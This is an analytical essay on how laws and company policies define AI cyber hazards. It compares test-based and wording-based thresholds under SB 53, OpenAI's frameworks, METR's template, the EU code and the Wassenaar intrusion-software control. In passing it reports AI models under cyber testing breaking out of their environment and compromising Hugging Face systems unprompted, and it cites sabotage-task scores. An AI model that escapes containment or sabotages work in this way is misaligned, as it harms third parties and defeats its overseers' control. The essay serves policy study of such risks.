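# Measurable definitions of AI cyber hazards: enforcement, legal clarity and what tests miss

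## Three ways to define a cyber hazard

A cyber hazard definition is the wording in a law, industry code or company policy that determines when an AI model's ability to attack computer systems creates duties for its developer. These definitions matter because language models that write software can also break into it, and the strongest now find previously unreported security flaws and turn them into working attacks. People disagree about whether the threshold for requiring precautions should rest on test results or on a description of the danger.

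Offensive cyber ability involves several skills. An attacker studies a target, finds a mistake in its software (a vulnerability), writes code that uses the mistake to take control of the machine (an exploit), and then moves through the network, gaining higher access rights along the way. A vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about is called a zero-day, and is especially useful to attackers because no patch exists yet. An AI model can advise a person on any of these steps, or it can work as an agent that runs commands, reads the results and chooses what to try next by itself.

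Defenders need most of the same skills as attackers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, gives the basic example of a model that identifies a vulnerability, which an attacker can exploit or a defender can patch first. OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that AI currently gives defenders an advantage that may not last. A definition can therefore leave out a dangerous model (a missed hazard) or include a harmless one (a false alarm). False alarms also harm security, because some of the people who lose access would have used the model to fix vulnerabilities.

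### What a definition sets in motion

A threshold is the level of ability or the test result at which a duty begins. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's voluntary safety policy, has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" one. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

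OpenAI went through this sequence in the summer of 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in testing. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, ran more evaluations, and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 that the model met the threshold. By then it had trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that can halt unauthorized actions, and decided to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. Two days later it released the model broadly. *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. Meeting the threshold changed the timing and conditions of the release but did not prevent it.

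California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in full in the AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its heaviest duties to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of its risk assessments no later than the model's release. It must also periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, and notify that office of a critical safety incident within 15 days. Revenue and computing power determine which companies have these duties, while the law's wording on hazards determines what they have to look for.

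### How testers measure the ability

Most evidence about a model's cyber ability comes from exercises such as capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the model hacks a prepared system to recover a hidden string. In a simple CTF, the string is in a file that only a web server's administrator can read, and the model has to find a way to read it. Scores can change quickly. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

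A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack and testers score how far it gets. The model might start with access to one office computer and have to reach a database several machines away. This is closer to a real intrusion than a single puzzle is, although the Frontier Model Forum points out that the simulated networks have no defenders.

Testers cannot responsibly have a model attack a real hospital, so they rely on proxy tasks, which stand in for a real-world ability they cannot test directly. To judge whether Astra could attack hardened systems (ones that their owners have patched and configured to resist intrusion), OpenAI had it write exploits for known flaws in a test called ExploitBench. Astra scored 100%, which means the test is saturated and cannot show whether a later model is more capable. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra's training data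 might have included the test material, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well on those too, and used two zero-days that it had discovered during the test.

Every such score depends on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A model that fails a challenge in a single chat reply may solve it when testers give it a command line, standard hacking software and fifty tries. Developers elicit performance in different ways, which the Frontier Model Forum gives as one reason their results are hard to compare.

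### Outcomes, capabilities and tasks

An outcome-based definition defines a hazard by the harm it could cause. SB 53 contains the best-known example. Under the text in AGORA, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also be of a listed type, which for cyber means that the model engaged in a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere in substantially similar form.

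The oversight condition makes the cyber clause narrower than its high harm thresholds alone would. In 2026, several OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although OpenAI had not instructed them to target it. Such conduct fits the clause if it causes enough harm. A criminal who steers a model through an attack on a payment network is a harder case. On a plain reading, the criminal supplies the human supervision, so the attack falls outside the clause however much money it destroys.

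Outcome wording names the harm people fear, but the risk of that harm is hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a comparison with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail. Nobody has such records for frontier AI. (The Forum calls limits on the size and likelihood of harm "risk thresholds" and uses "outcome-based" for lists of threat scenarios.) California's legislators left the problem of estimating risk to the companies by having each large developer define its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

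What the companies write is mostly capability-based. A definition of this form describes what a model could do or enable someone to do, in words and without a named test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has three cyber tiers:

- At Tier 1 the model offers roughly what public resources offer, or gives material technical help to operations that use known methods.
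- At Tier 2 it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks, for instance because it can run a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or can find and exploit "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" in the same way.
- At Tier 3, which repeats the wording of the Critical threshold, a model with tools can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many hardened critical systems with no human intervention, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone.

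This definition is much closer to something a tester could check than a forecast of deaths is, and it also covers attacks by criminals who use the model. But it depends heavily on how "reasonably," "substantial" and "operationally relevant" are interpreted. OpenAI sets performance levels on its proxy tests in advance, as signs that a model may have reached a new tier, but makes the final determination by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges the difficulty more bluntly in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It states that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a risk threshold, and concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It handles cyber offense under SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. The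 wording of these policies can also change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the *Preparedness Framework* was under revision.

A task-anchored definition ties the line to a model's results on specified tasks under specified conditions. The clearest wording is in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a non-binding template for a hypothetical developer from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR describes the danger as a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. It then sets a measurable threshold for that tier, which a model reaches when, after elicitation, it succeeds at least half the time on hacking challenges that would take "a median human expert" eight hours.

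Specific duties follow from the number. Before developing such a model, the company must secure it against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, it must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber functions, monitor for criminal use, and train and filter the model against harmful answers. METR adds that developers may want further tiers for the help a model gives human attackers. A test of what the model achieves alone does not measure this help.

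### One model under three definitions

Suppose a large developer in California has finished a model and wants to release it next month. Working alone, the model solves 55% of a set of challenges that take a median expert eight hours each. It completes a whole attack on a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. With a security engineer guiding it, it has found two zero-days in widely used server software. No one has tested it against a live network with human defenders.

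Under METR's wording, the 55% score makes the safeguards mandatory. The company needs a test report with enough detail about the challenges, the human times and the elicitation for someone else to check the score. The simulated attack and the zero-days don't affect the classification, so the model would have stayed below the tier if it had scored 45%.

Under OpenAI's Tier 2, the company would need more evidence. Someone would have to decide whether the simulated network was "reasonably hardened" and whether one success in ten amounts to automating an attack. The zero-days look important here, but an engineer helped find them, so the company would want to know how much of the work the model did. It would probably hire outside experts to attack hardened targets with the model. It might also run a controlled trial comparing people who attempt attacks using the model with people using a search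 engine. Even then, two careful teams could reach different conclusions. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, it treated the model as having crossed it, but the tier's wording does not require other companies to do the same.

SB 53's definition requires the company to make a forecast. No test produces one directly, and the law prescribes no score that would settle the question. The company would have to describe plausible incidents, such as an unsupervised copy of the model spreading through hospital networks, and estimate the likelihood and harm of each. The one-in-ten attack matters because no person steered it. The guided discovery of zero-days matters less than it did under Tier 2, because the clause covers only what the model does without meaningful supervision. The company would then publish a summary of its assessment at or before release.

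So the same four facts matter to different degrees under each definition, and the one that most worries a security engineer, probably the zero-days, does not decide the outcome under any of them. The task-anchored definition is the quickest to apply here, and its result is the easiest to check, because it leaves out most of what the company knows.

### What the companies agree on

The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' published thresholds in February 2026 and found that they typically contain versions of two core ideas. The first is non-expert uplift, which means that the model significantly enables people with limited cybersecurity expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks. The second is autonomy, which means that the model can carry out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker.

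The companies agree on which dangers to watch but not on where the line falls. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor" with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, while Microsoft's "Critical" level covers help to both a low-skilled actor and a well-resourced expert. Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale." Meta specifies the target, a corporate network with up-to-date patches and multi-factor login, and has a separate threshold for large-scale fraud and scams. The Forum acknowledges that words like "significant," "meaningful" and "material" leave developers to use their own judgment, and that there is limited consensus on what counts as best-practice security. It also advises against basing a decision on any single evaluation, while admitting that no one yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. These admissions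 deserve some weight because the companies supplied both the thresholds and the expert discussions behind the report.

### The drunkard's search

A familiar objection to drawing the line by tests is the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where measurement is easy rather than where the thing sought is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys somewhere else but searches under a streetlamp because the light is better there.

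In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on the behavioral sciences, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke to make a point about method, which he called "the principle of the drunkard's search." He was criticizing the habit of judging a logic of research by its own virtues rather than by whether it illuminated what scientists actually did, and he thought much work in behavioral science had the same fault. Under his companion principle, the law of the instrument, a small boy with a hammer will find that everything needs pounding. A regulator with a good set of CTFs may be tempted to look for hazards only where CTFs can detect them, and to use CTFs to test for every hazard.

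Later work suggests that more data can make a search less successful. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* describes a laboratory experiment in which revealing the value of one attractive project lowered participants' payoffs and led to fewer breakthroughs, because people relied on others' findings and generated less new data. The participants were searching for discoveries, and regulators looking for dangers may behave differently. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a post on a physics blog, points out that scientists, unlike the drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight, build equipment. Someone who needs night-vision goggles to search the dark park should assemble them where the light is good. Similarly, crude cyber tests may help testers learn to build better ones.

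Supporters of task-anchored definitions argue that a duty is of little use if nobody can show that a company has breached it. With a named test and a stated pass mark, an auditor can repeat the measurement and a regulator can hold two developers to the same standard. Supporters accept that the test will be imperfect, but would rather improve it than let each company interpret qualitative terms for itself.

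Their opponents reply that the worst attacks depend on patience, concealment and live adversaries, which tests reproduce badly. They argue that a definition based on test scores will be shaped by what is easy to test, and a dangerous model can then pass and be certified. They would accept a vaguer definition, and more argument over how to apply it, to keep the law focused on the harm itself.

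## What enforcement needs from a definition

The main argument for drawing the line by tests is that they help settle disputes in which a regulator says a model falls under the law and the company disagrees. The definition has to give the company fair notice, let the regulator prove its claim with evidence that a court can examine, treat similar models alike, and leave the company a way to contest the finding.

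Much depends on a law's wording. For example, one law might cover any model that could "significantly enhance" a person's ability to carry out a cyberattack, while another might cover any model that solves at least half of a named set of eight-hour hacking challenges, with stated tools and a fixed budget for each attempt.

### The four demands

Fair notice means that a company can work out whether the law applies before it acts. Under the test-based law, engineers can run the challenges during training, see the score rise from 38% to 46%, and start on safeguards before it reaches 50%. Under "significantly enhance," they first have to decide what to compare the model with. A search engine, last year's model and a rival's free downloadable model would each give a different answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers who measure risk against a baseline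 have chosen quite different ones, including human performance. The engineers would also need to know whose ability counts, because a model that makes a beginner dangerous may not help a professional.

If the regulator sues under the test-based law, its proof consists of the challenge files, the settings and the logs of each attempt, and an expert witness can rerun the test. Under the "significantly enhance" standard, it might commission a trial in which 30% of novices complete an attack with the model and 12% complete it without. That would be good evidence, but the court would still have to decide whether a difference of 18 percentage points is significant, because the law sets no threshold.

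The test-based law treats like cases alike, so two developers whose models both score 55% have the same duties. Under "significantly enhance," a cautious developer may decide that its model qualifies and spend months on safeguards, while a rival with an equally capable model decides that its own does not and releases first. Equally capable models can be expected to get equal scores only if testers elicit their capabilities equally well.

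A company that wants to contest a score can point to a particular mistake, such as a challenge whose solution was already on the web or a badly configured server that exposed the password. Testers can then fix the fault and repeat the test. A company contesting a finding that its model "significantly enhances" attackers can mostly offer its own experts' opinion. However, under the test-based law, a company whose model scores 55% can't escape the duties by proving that the model is useless against real networks, a defense the vaguer law allows.

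The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Union's safety code for general-purpose AI worried about this kind of defense. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked for a "rapid and reliable" way for developers to contest the legal presumption that a model trained with enough computing power poses systemic risk.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what someone can measure. It adds that most risks, unlike thresholds, vary continuously. Under a 50% threshold, for example, duties would apply to a model at 51% but not to one at 49%, even though the second is hardly safer.

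### How vague a US law can be

In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires laws to give fair notice, and courts can strike down a law as "void for vagueness." The usual test comes from the 1972 Supreme Court case *Grayned v. City of Rockford*. A law must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits, and it must give police, judges and juries enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

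Courts apply the vagueness test much more loosely to business regulation, so "significantly enhance" may survive it. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs." It reasoned that businesses plan ahead, can look up the law before they act, and can often ask the authorities what it means. It also said that courts should tolerate more vagueness where the penalties are civil. A business that challenges such a law as a whole has to show that it is vague in all its applications, which is very hard if the law obviously covers even one model.

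Frontier developers employ lawyers and talk to regulators, and the penalties in California's SB 53 are civil, so a phrase like "significantly enhance" would probably survive a legal challenge.

Criminal penalties would make a vague definition riskier. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that covered earlier crimes posing a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another." To apply it, judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate its risk, and decide how much risk was enough. In the same opinion, the Court accepted laws that apply a term like "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. A capability-based definition falls somewhere between these, because testers can examine a real model but have to imagine the attacker whose ability it enhances. A legislature that wanted to send executives to prison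 would have good reason to include a numerical threshold in the definition.

### Rules, standards and the number of cases

In ordinary civil regulation, US constitutional law leaves legislators fairly free to choose between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the legal test in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to judge case by case what it requires. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow treated the choice as largely a question of cost in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

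He argues that a rule usually costs more to write than a standard, because the authorities have to investigate the problem and settle the details before anyone acts. A rule then makes it cheaper for people the law might cover to get advice on what it means for them. Adjudication is cheaper too, because much of the work of giving the law its content is already done. With a standard, a court or agency has to do that work before it can apply the law to what somebody did.

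The authorities pay for the writing once, but the other costs recur. So the number of cases matters a great deal, and a rule is the cheaper choice when

*W* < (*n* × *A*) + (*m* × *J*)

Here *W* is the extra cost of writing the rule, *n* is the number of times someone needs advice, and *A* is what the rule saves each time. *m* is the number of disputes, and *J* is what the rule saves in each. Millions of people drive every day, so a speed limit easily repays the cost of setting it.

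Kaplow also argued that when people can learn what a rule requires with little effort or expense, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content they will discover only after they act.

Frontier models differ from driving in almost every way. The chairs of the EU code assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have its systemic-risk duties. As an invented example, suppose ten developers each release three major models a year, so 30 models need classifying. Suppose too that a rule based on a good set of cyber tests costs $20 million more to write into law than a standard based on a phrase, but saves $300,000 in advice per model and $2 million in each of two disputes a year. The rule then saves $13 million a year. The standard is cheaper if the tests become useless after one year, but the rule is cheaper if they last two, because the savings reach $26 million.

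The speed of AI progress is therefore a serious problem for rules. OpenAI's scores on one hacking exercise nearly tripled in three months of 2025, and a legislature can't rewrite a statute that often. The small number of developers also weakens the argument from behavior, since each can afford expert advice under either kind of law.

But this only partly favors standards. Companies already build cyber tests for their own use, so a regulator who adopts one doesn't pay the full cost of developing it, and several governments could share the same test. Developers also know far more about their models than regulators do, and a standard gives them more room to use that knowledge selectively. Most importantly, if a court works out what "significantly enhance" means only after a disastrous attack, its ruling comes too late to prevent that attack. A regulator could avoid this by judging each model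 before release, but it would need enough expert staff to do so quickly.

Kaplow separated this question from how detailed a law should be, though people often confuse the two. A rule can be complicated. For example, a definition that combined five kinds of test, with different pass marks for attacks on phones and on power stations, would still be a rule. It would probably miss fewer dangerous models than a single score, but it would take more work to write and replace.

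### Principles now and rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) applied the same choice to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules* and recommended starting near the standards end. Their "principles" are roughly what Kaplow calls standards. Under their proposal, governments would require companies to follow high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies comply, and build up regulators' expertise in the meantime. The requirements would probably become more specific over time.

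Schuett and colleagues grant that rules are better for enforcement. In their comparison, rules give more legal certainty, cost less to enforce, make compliance easier to verify, and formally treat every company the same. Principles let a regulator treat companies differently, for instance because of their compliance history. But authorities can write a principle before they know what good conduct looks like, and they don't have to update it as often. Schuett and colleagues also warn that companies may game rules, and cite Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests.

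They wanted duties about capability thresholds to stay abstract because the risks were poorly understood and changing quickly, attempts to set thresholds were new, nobody had established best practices for testing dangerous capabilities, and experts disagreed about which safeguards a given capability called for. They also wanted requirements for testing methods to stay abstract, and thought that even standards bodies should avoid prescribing them, because each developer knows best how to bring out its own model's abilities.

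On reporting, however, Schuett and colleagues thought that governments could already be quite specific about the information they wanted, and had good reason to be, since companies have incentives to withhold it. This suggests that a law could define the hazard in words but list exactly which test results a company must hand over. That would meet much of the demand for proof without setting a pass mark.

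The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if people contest them. One is that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. That still seemed true in Europe a year later, when the chairs of the EU code backed a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. Another is that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, which makes it risky to let developers interpret the principles. Close oversight is supposed to manage that risk, so the approach is weakest in the early years, when regulators have the least expertise.

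Regulation can also become less specific over time. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants but moved toward principles from the 1990s onward, after concluding that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents. Schuett and colleagues point out that these regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology; AI regulators don't have that advantage.

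### The intrusion software control

Governments have already tried to define a cyber hazard by technical function. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013, its 41 members added controls relating to "intrusion software," largely out of concern about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

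According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Broad New Licensing Requirements for Exports Involving Cybersecurity Technology* (2015), the definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change the way a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. The drafters tried to be careful by leaving out debuggers and some other common tools, and by controlling the products for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software instead of the intrusion software itself. They also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software.

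The American version appeared in May 2015 in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. The bureau proposed to require a license for exports to every destination except Canada. The proposal explicitly covered penetration-testing products, which security teams use to attack their own or their clients' networks to find weak points. It also covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. The bureau would normally refuse a license for anything with zero-day exploit capabilities.

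Under the rule, a researcher in the United States who found a flaw in a web browser might have needed a license before sending unpublished details of how to exploit it to a colleague in Germany. Waiting for the license would have left users exposed for longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have suspected this kind of problem, because it asked the public whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

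Many people said it would. Sergey Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the language "overbroad, vague" and said it would damage American cyber-defense companies and researchers. He found it still overbroad and vague after the bureau's follow-up explanations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) reported that by September the bureau had announced it was dropping the plan.

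In 2017, the Wassenaar states revised the control to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the software entry to tools for generating, delivering, or exercising "command and control" over intrusion software. The United States published its own version in 2021, with a license exception that allows many exports. The exception excludes exports to certain governments and cases where the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item to attack systems without their owners' permission.

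Bratus's two complaints need different remedies. Sharper wording or a test could have fixed the vagueness. An engineer could run a product's output on a protected computer and see whether it evades the monitoring tools and changes how a program runs. But penetration-testing products would still meet that definition, because they do what an attacker's tools do. The solution to that problem was to look at who receives a tool and why, which an engineer can't learn by testing the software. A model's score on hacking challenges has the same limitation, since a model that scores well is useful to both attackers and defenders.

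The consequences of a false alarm also matter. Under the American draft, anyone who wanted to share a covered item abroad would have had to apply for a license first. If developers only have to check who their customers are before giving them the strongest cyber functions, a false alarm harms defenders much less, and a broad definition is easier to accept.

### Measurable tiers in the EU code

The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes the hazard broadly and requires it to be measured. Companies sign the code voluntarily as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code describes "cyber offence" as risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks," for instance against power or water systems. A model can create such a risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, or by making their operations much more damaging,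 perhaps by finding vulnerabilities or writing exploits automatically.

That wording has the same gaps as "significantly enhance." The cyber offence clause gives no figures for an attacker's team size, time or budget, although the code specifies these elsewhere. In its provisions on protecting models from theft, it describes an outside, non-state threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

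Next, a company must set its own risk tiers for each risk that the code names, including cyber offence. The tiers must be "measurable" and defined in terms of model capabilities, although the company may add other criteria such as risk estimates. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must then apply a safety margin that allows for errors such as under-elicitation.

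The code doesn't define "measurable." One company might meet the requirement with a threshold like METR's, a success rate on challenges of a stated length. Another might write that a tier begins when expert reviewers agree that the model gives substantial help to criminals, and argue that the panel's vote is a measurement. Companies can also choose different tiers, so the requirement does much more to clarify what each company must do and to help prove violations than to ensure that similar companies are treated alike.

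The code is more exact about the evidence. Evaluations must be reproducible, meaning others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can show this by having an independent party reproduce the result, or by securely giving the EU's AI Office enough of the test data, code and elicitation methods. The company must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. A regulator could use that material to check a company's score even where the regulator disagreed with the tier.

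The code attaches a legal consequence directly to test scores in one place. A company can skip the usual independent external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to an older one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

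### What companies have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the best available picture of how specifically companies define their own thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work at or with SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment). One or two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

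The overall scores are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from things that at least one competitor already does.

Quantitative capability thresholds are closest to what a task-anchored definition needs, but 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or below on them. Many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. Companies scored somewhat better on thresholds described in words, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each at 50%. The best numerical example, from OpenAI, concerns AI that speeds up AI research rather than cyber. It describes a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. For cyber, Meta refers to a model that can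 "reliably" solve complex CTFs as well as a professional would. An auditor would know what kind of test to run, but not which challenges to include or how often the model must solve them to count as reliable.

Companies were even vaguer about safeguards. None scored above 10% for stating a measurable level that its protections against misuse must reach, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

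These scores have limits as evidence about cyber thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks promise, so a company with strict internal practices and a thin public document would score badly. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational and wasn't designed to test compliance with the EU code, so a low score doesn't mean that a company has broken its commitments under that code. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, not the separate framework that covers its cyber duties under SB 53. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The finding about numbers is probably the most robust, because a reader can check fairly easily whether a framework contains any.

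The lack of numbers matters more now that laws rely on these documents. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The state can prove a violation more easily if a company promised to act when its model passes 50% on a named test than if it promised to act on "meaningful uplift", so companies have an incentive to keep their commitments vague. The vagueness doctrine doesn't help the public here, because it protects companies from vague laws but doesn't require them to write clear frameworks.

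A developer can easily drop numerical thresholds from its own framework. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

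## Two disputes of 2026 that no agreed test could settle

In 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide. Both disputes were about whether a model needed more precautions than its developer had taken, and in each case the two sides had no test they both accepted.

### The model OpenAI couldn't rule out

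OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. The company wrote in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached its High threshold for cyber capability. But it couldn't rule that out, so for the first time it treated a model as High in this area and applied the matching safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity."

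The precaution followed from three tests with preset levels. On professional capture-the-flag challenges, the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, where a model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications, it scored 90% and the older model scored 87%. Its clearest gain was on a cyber range, where it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks and the older model completed 8. No earlier model had passed all three tests.

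OpenAI considers these passes necessary for High but not sufficient, because the tests leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. The model failed a range exercise that required it to evade detection software. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks. Given this mixed evidence, a less cautious company could have kept the model below High.

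High had no fixed meaning either. The *Preparedness Framework* defines it in almost the same words as Tier 2, including automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets." In a December 2025 post, OpenAI explained it as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems," or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that automated noisy attacks on ordinary company networks, using only known flaws, could meet the framework's definition but not the post's.

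Nobody had to resolve this for GPT-5.3-Codex, since OpenAI accepted the label. The argument was over what the label required.

### The disputed wording

A table in the framework lists each threshold, the risk it creates and the safeguards it calls for. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI wrote "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and added that this was "for large-scale internal deployment." These safeguards protect against the model itself, for example if it sabotages research or copies itself out of the company's systems. The risk column includes a further condition. A model that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring might, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability," undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy means that a model can carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for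 a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had already added a note to the system card calling its own wording "ambiguous." It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

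The critics seem to have the better reading. The condition about autonomy appears in the framework's explanation of the risk, not in the requirement itself. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a company can make to show that its protections against a misaligned model are good enough. This suggests that a developer that thinks its model lacks autonomy should still go through the safeguards process and make the argument there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

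OpenAI's reading has some basis, though. The table's last column lists "risk-specific" guidelines, so it's reasonable to interpret each safeguard in light of the risk beside it, and that risk does depend on autonomy.

If the critics are right, OpenAI probably fell short. It monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledges in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. Even then, someone would have to decide whether the internal use was "large-scale," because the table gives no number for that term.

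### Autonomy without a test

If OpenAI is right, the dispute depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" such capabilities, citing proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts. One of the proxies was TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on the command line. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy.

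Other results in the system card are mixed. OpenAI thought the cyber range results suggested better "long-horizon autonomy." The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deception but gave the model 0.88 out of 1 on a set of sabotage tasks, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It cautioned that such gains weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model is unable to do. The Midas Project said OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

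OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model had it. It also couldn't properly measure the model's long-range autonomy, but assumed that the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, the safeguards would have applied under either reading of the framework.

OpenAI could answer that it can almost never rule out autonomy without a good test, so extending the precaution would make the condition meaningless. That is a fair point, but it is a reason not to make a safeguard depend on autonomy before anyone knows how to measure it. Neither the Midas Project nor OpenAI could prove whether the model had the capability.

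### How SB 53 makes a promise enforceable

Two years earlier, this dispute would have concerned a voluntary policy. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, legally requires a company to follow its framework and forbids misleading statements about compliance. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. A company violates the law when its conduct differs from what it wrote.

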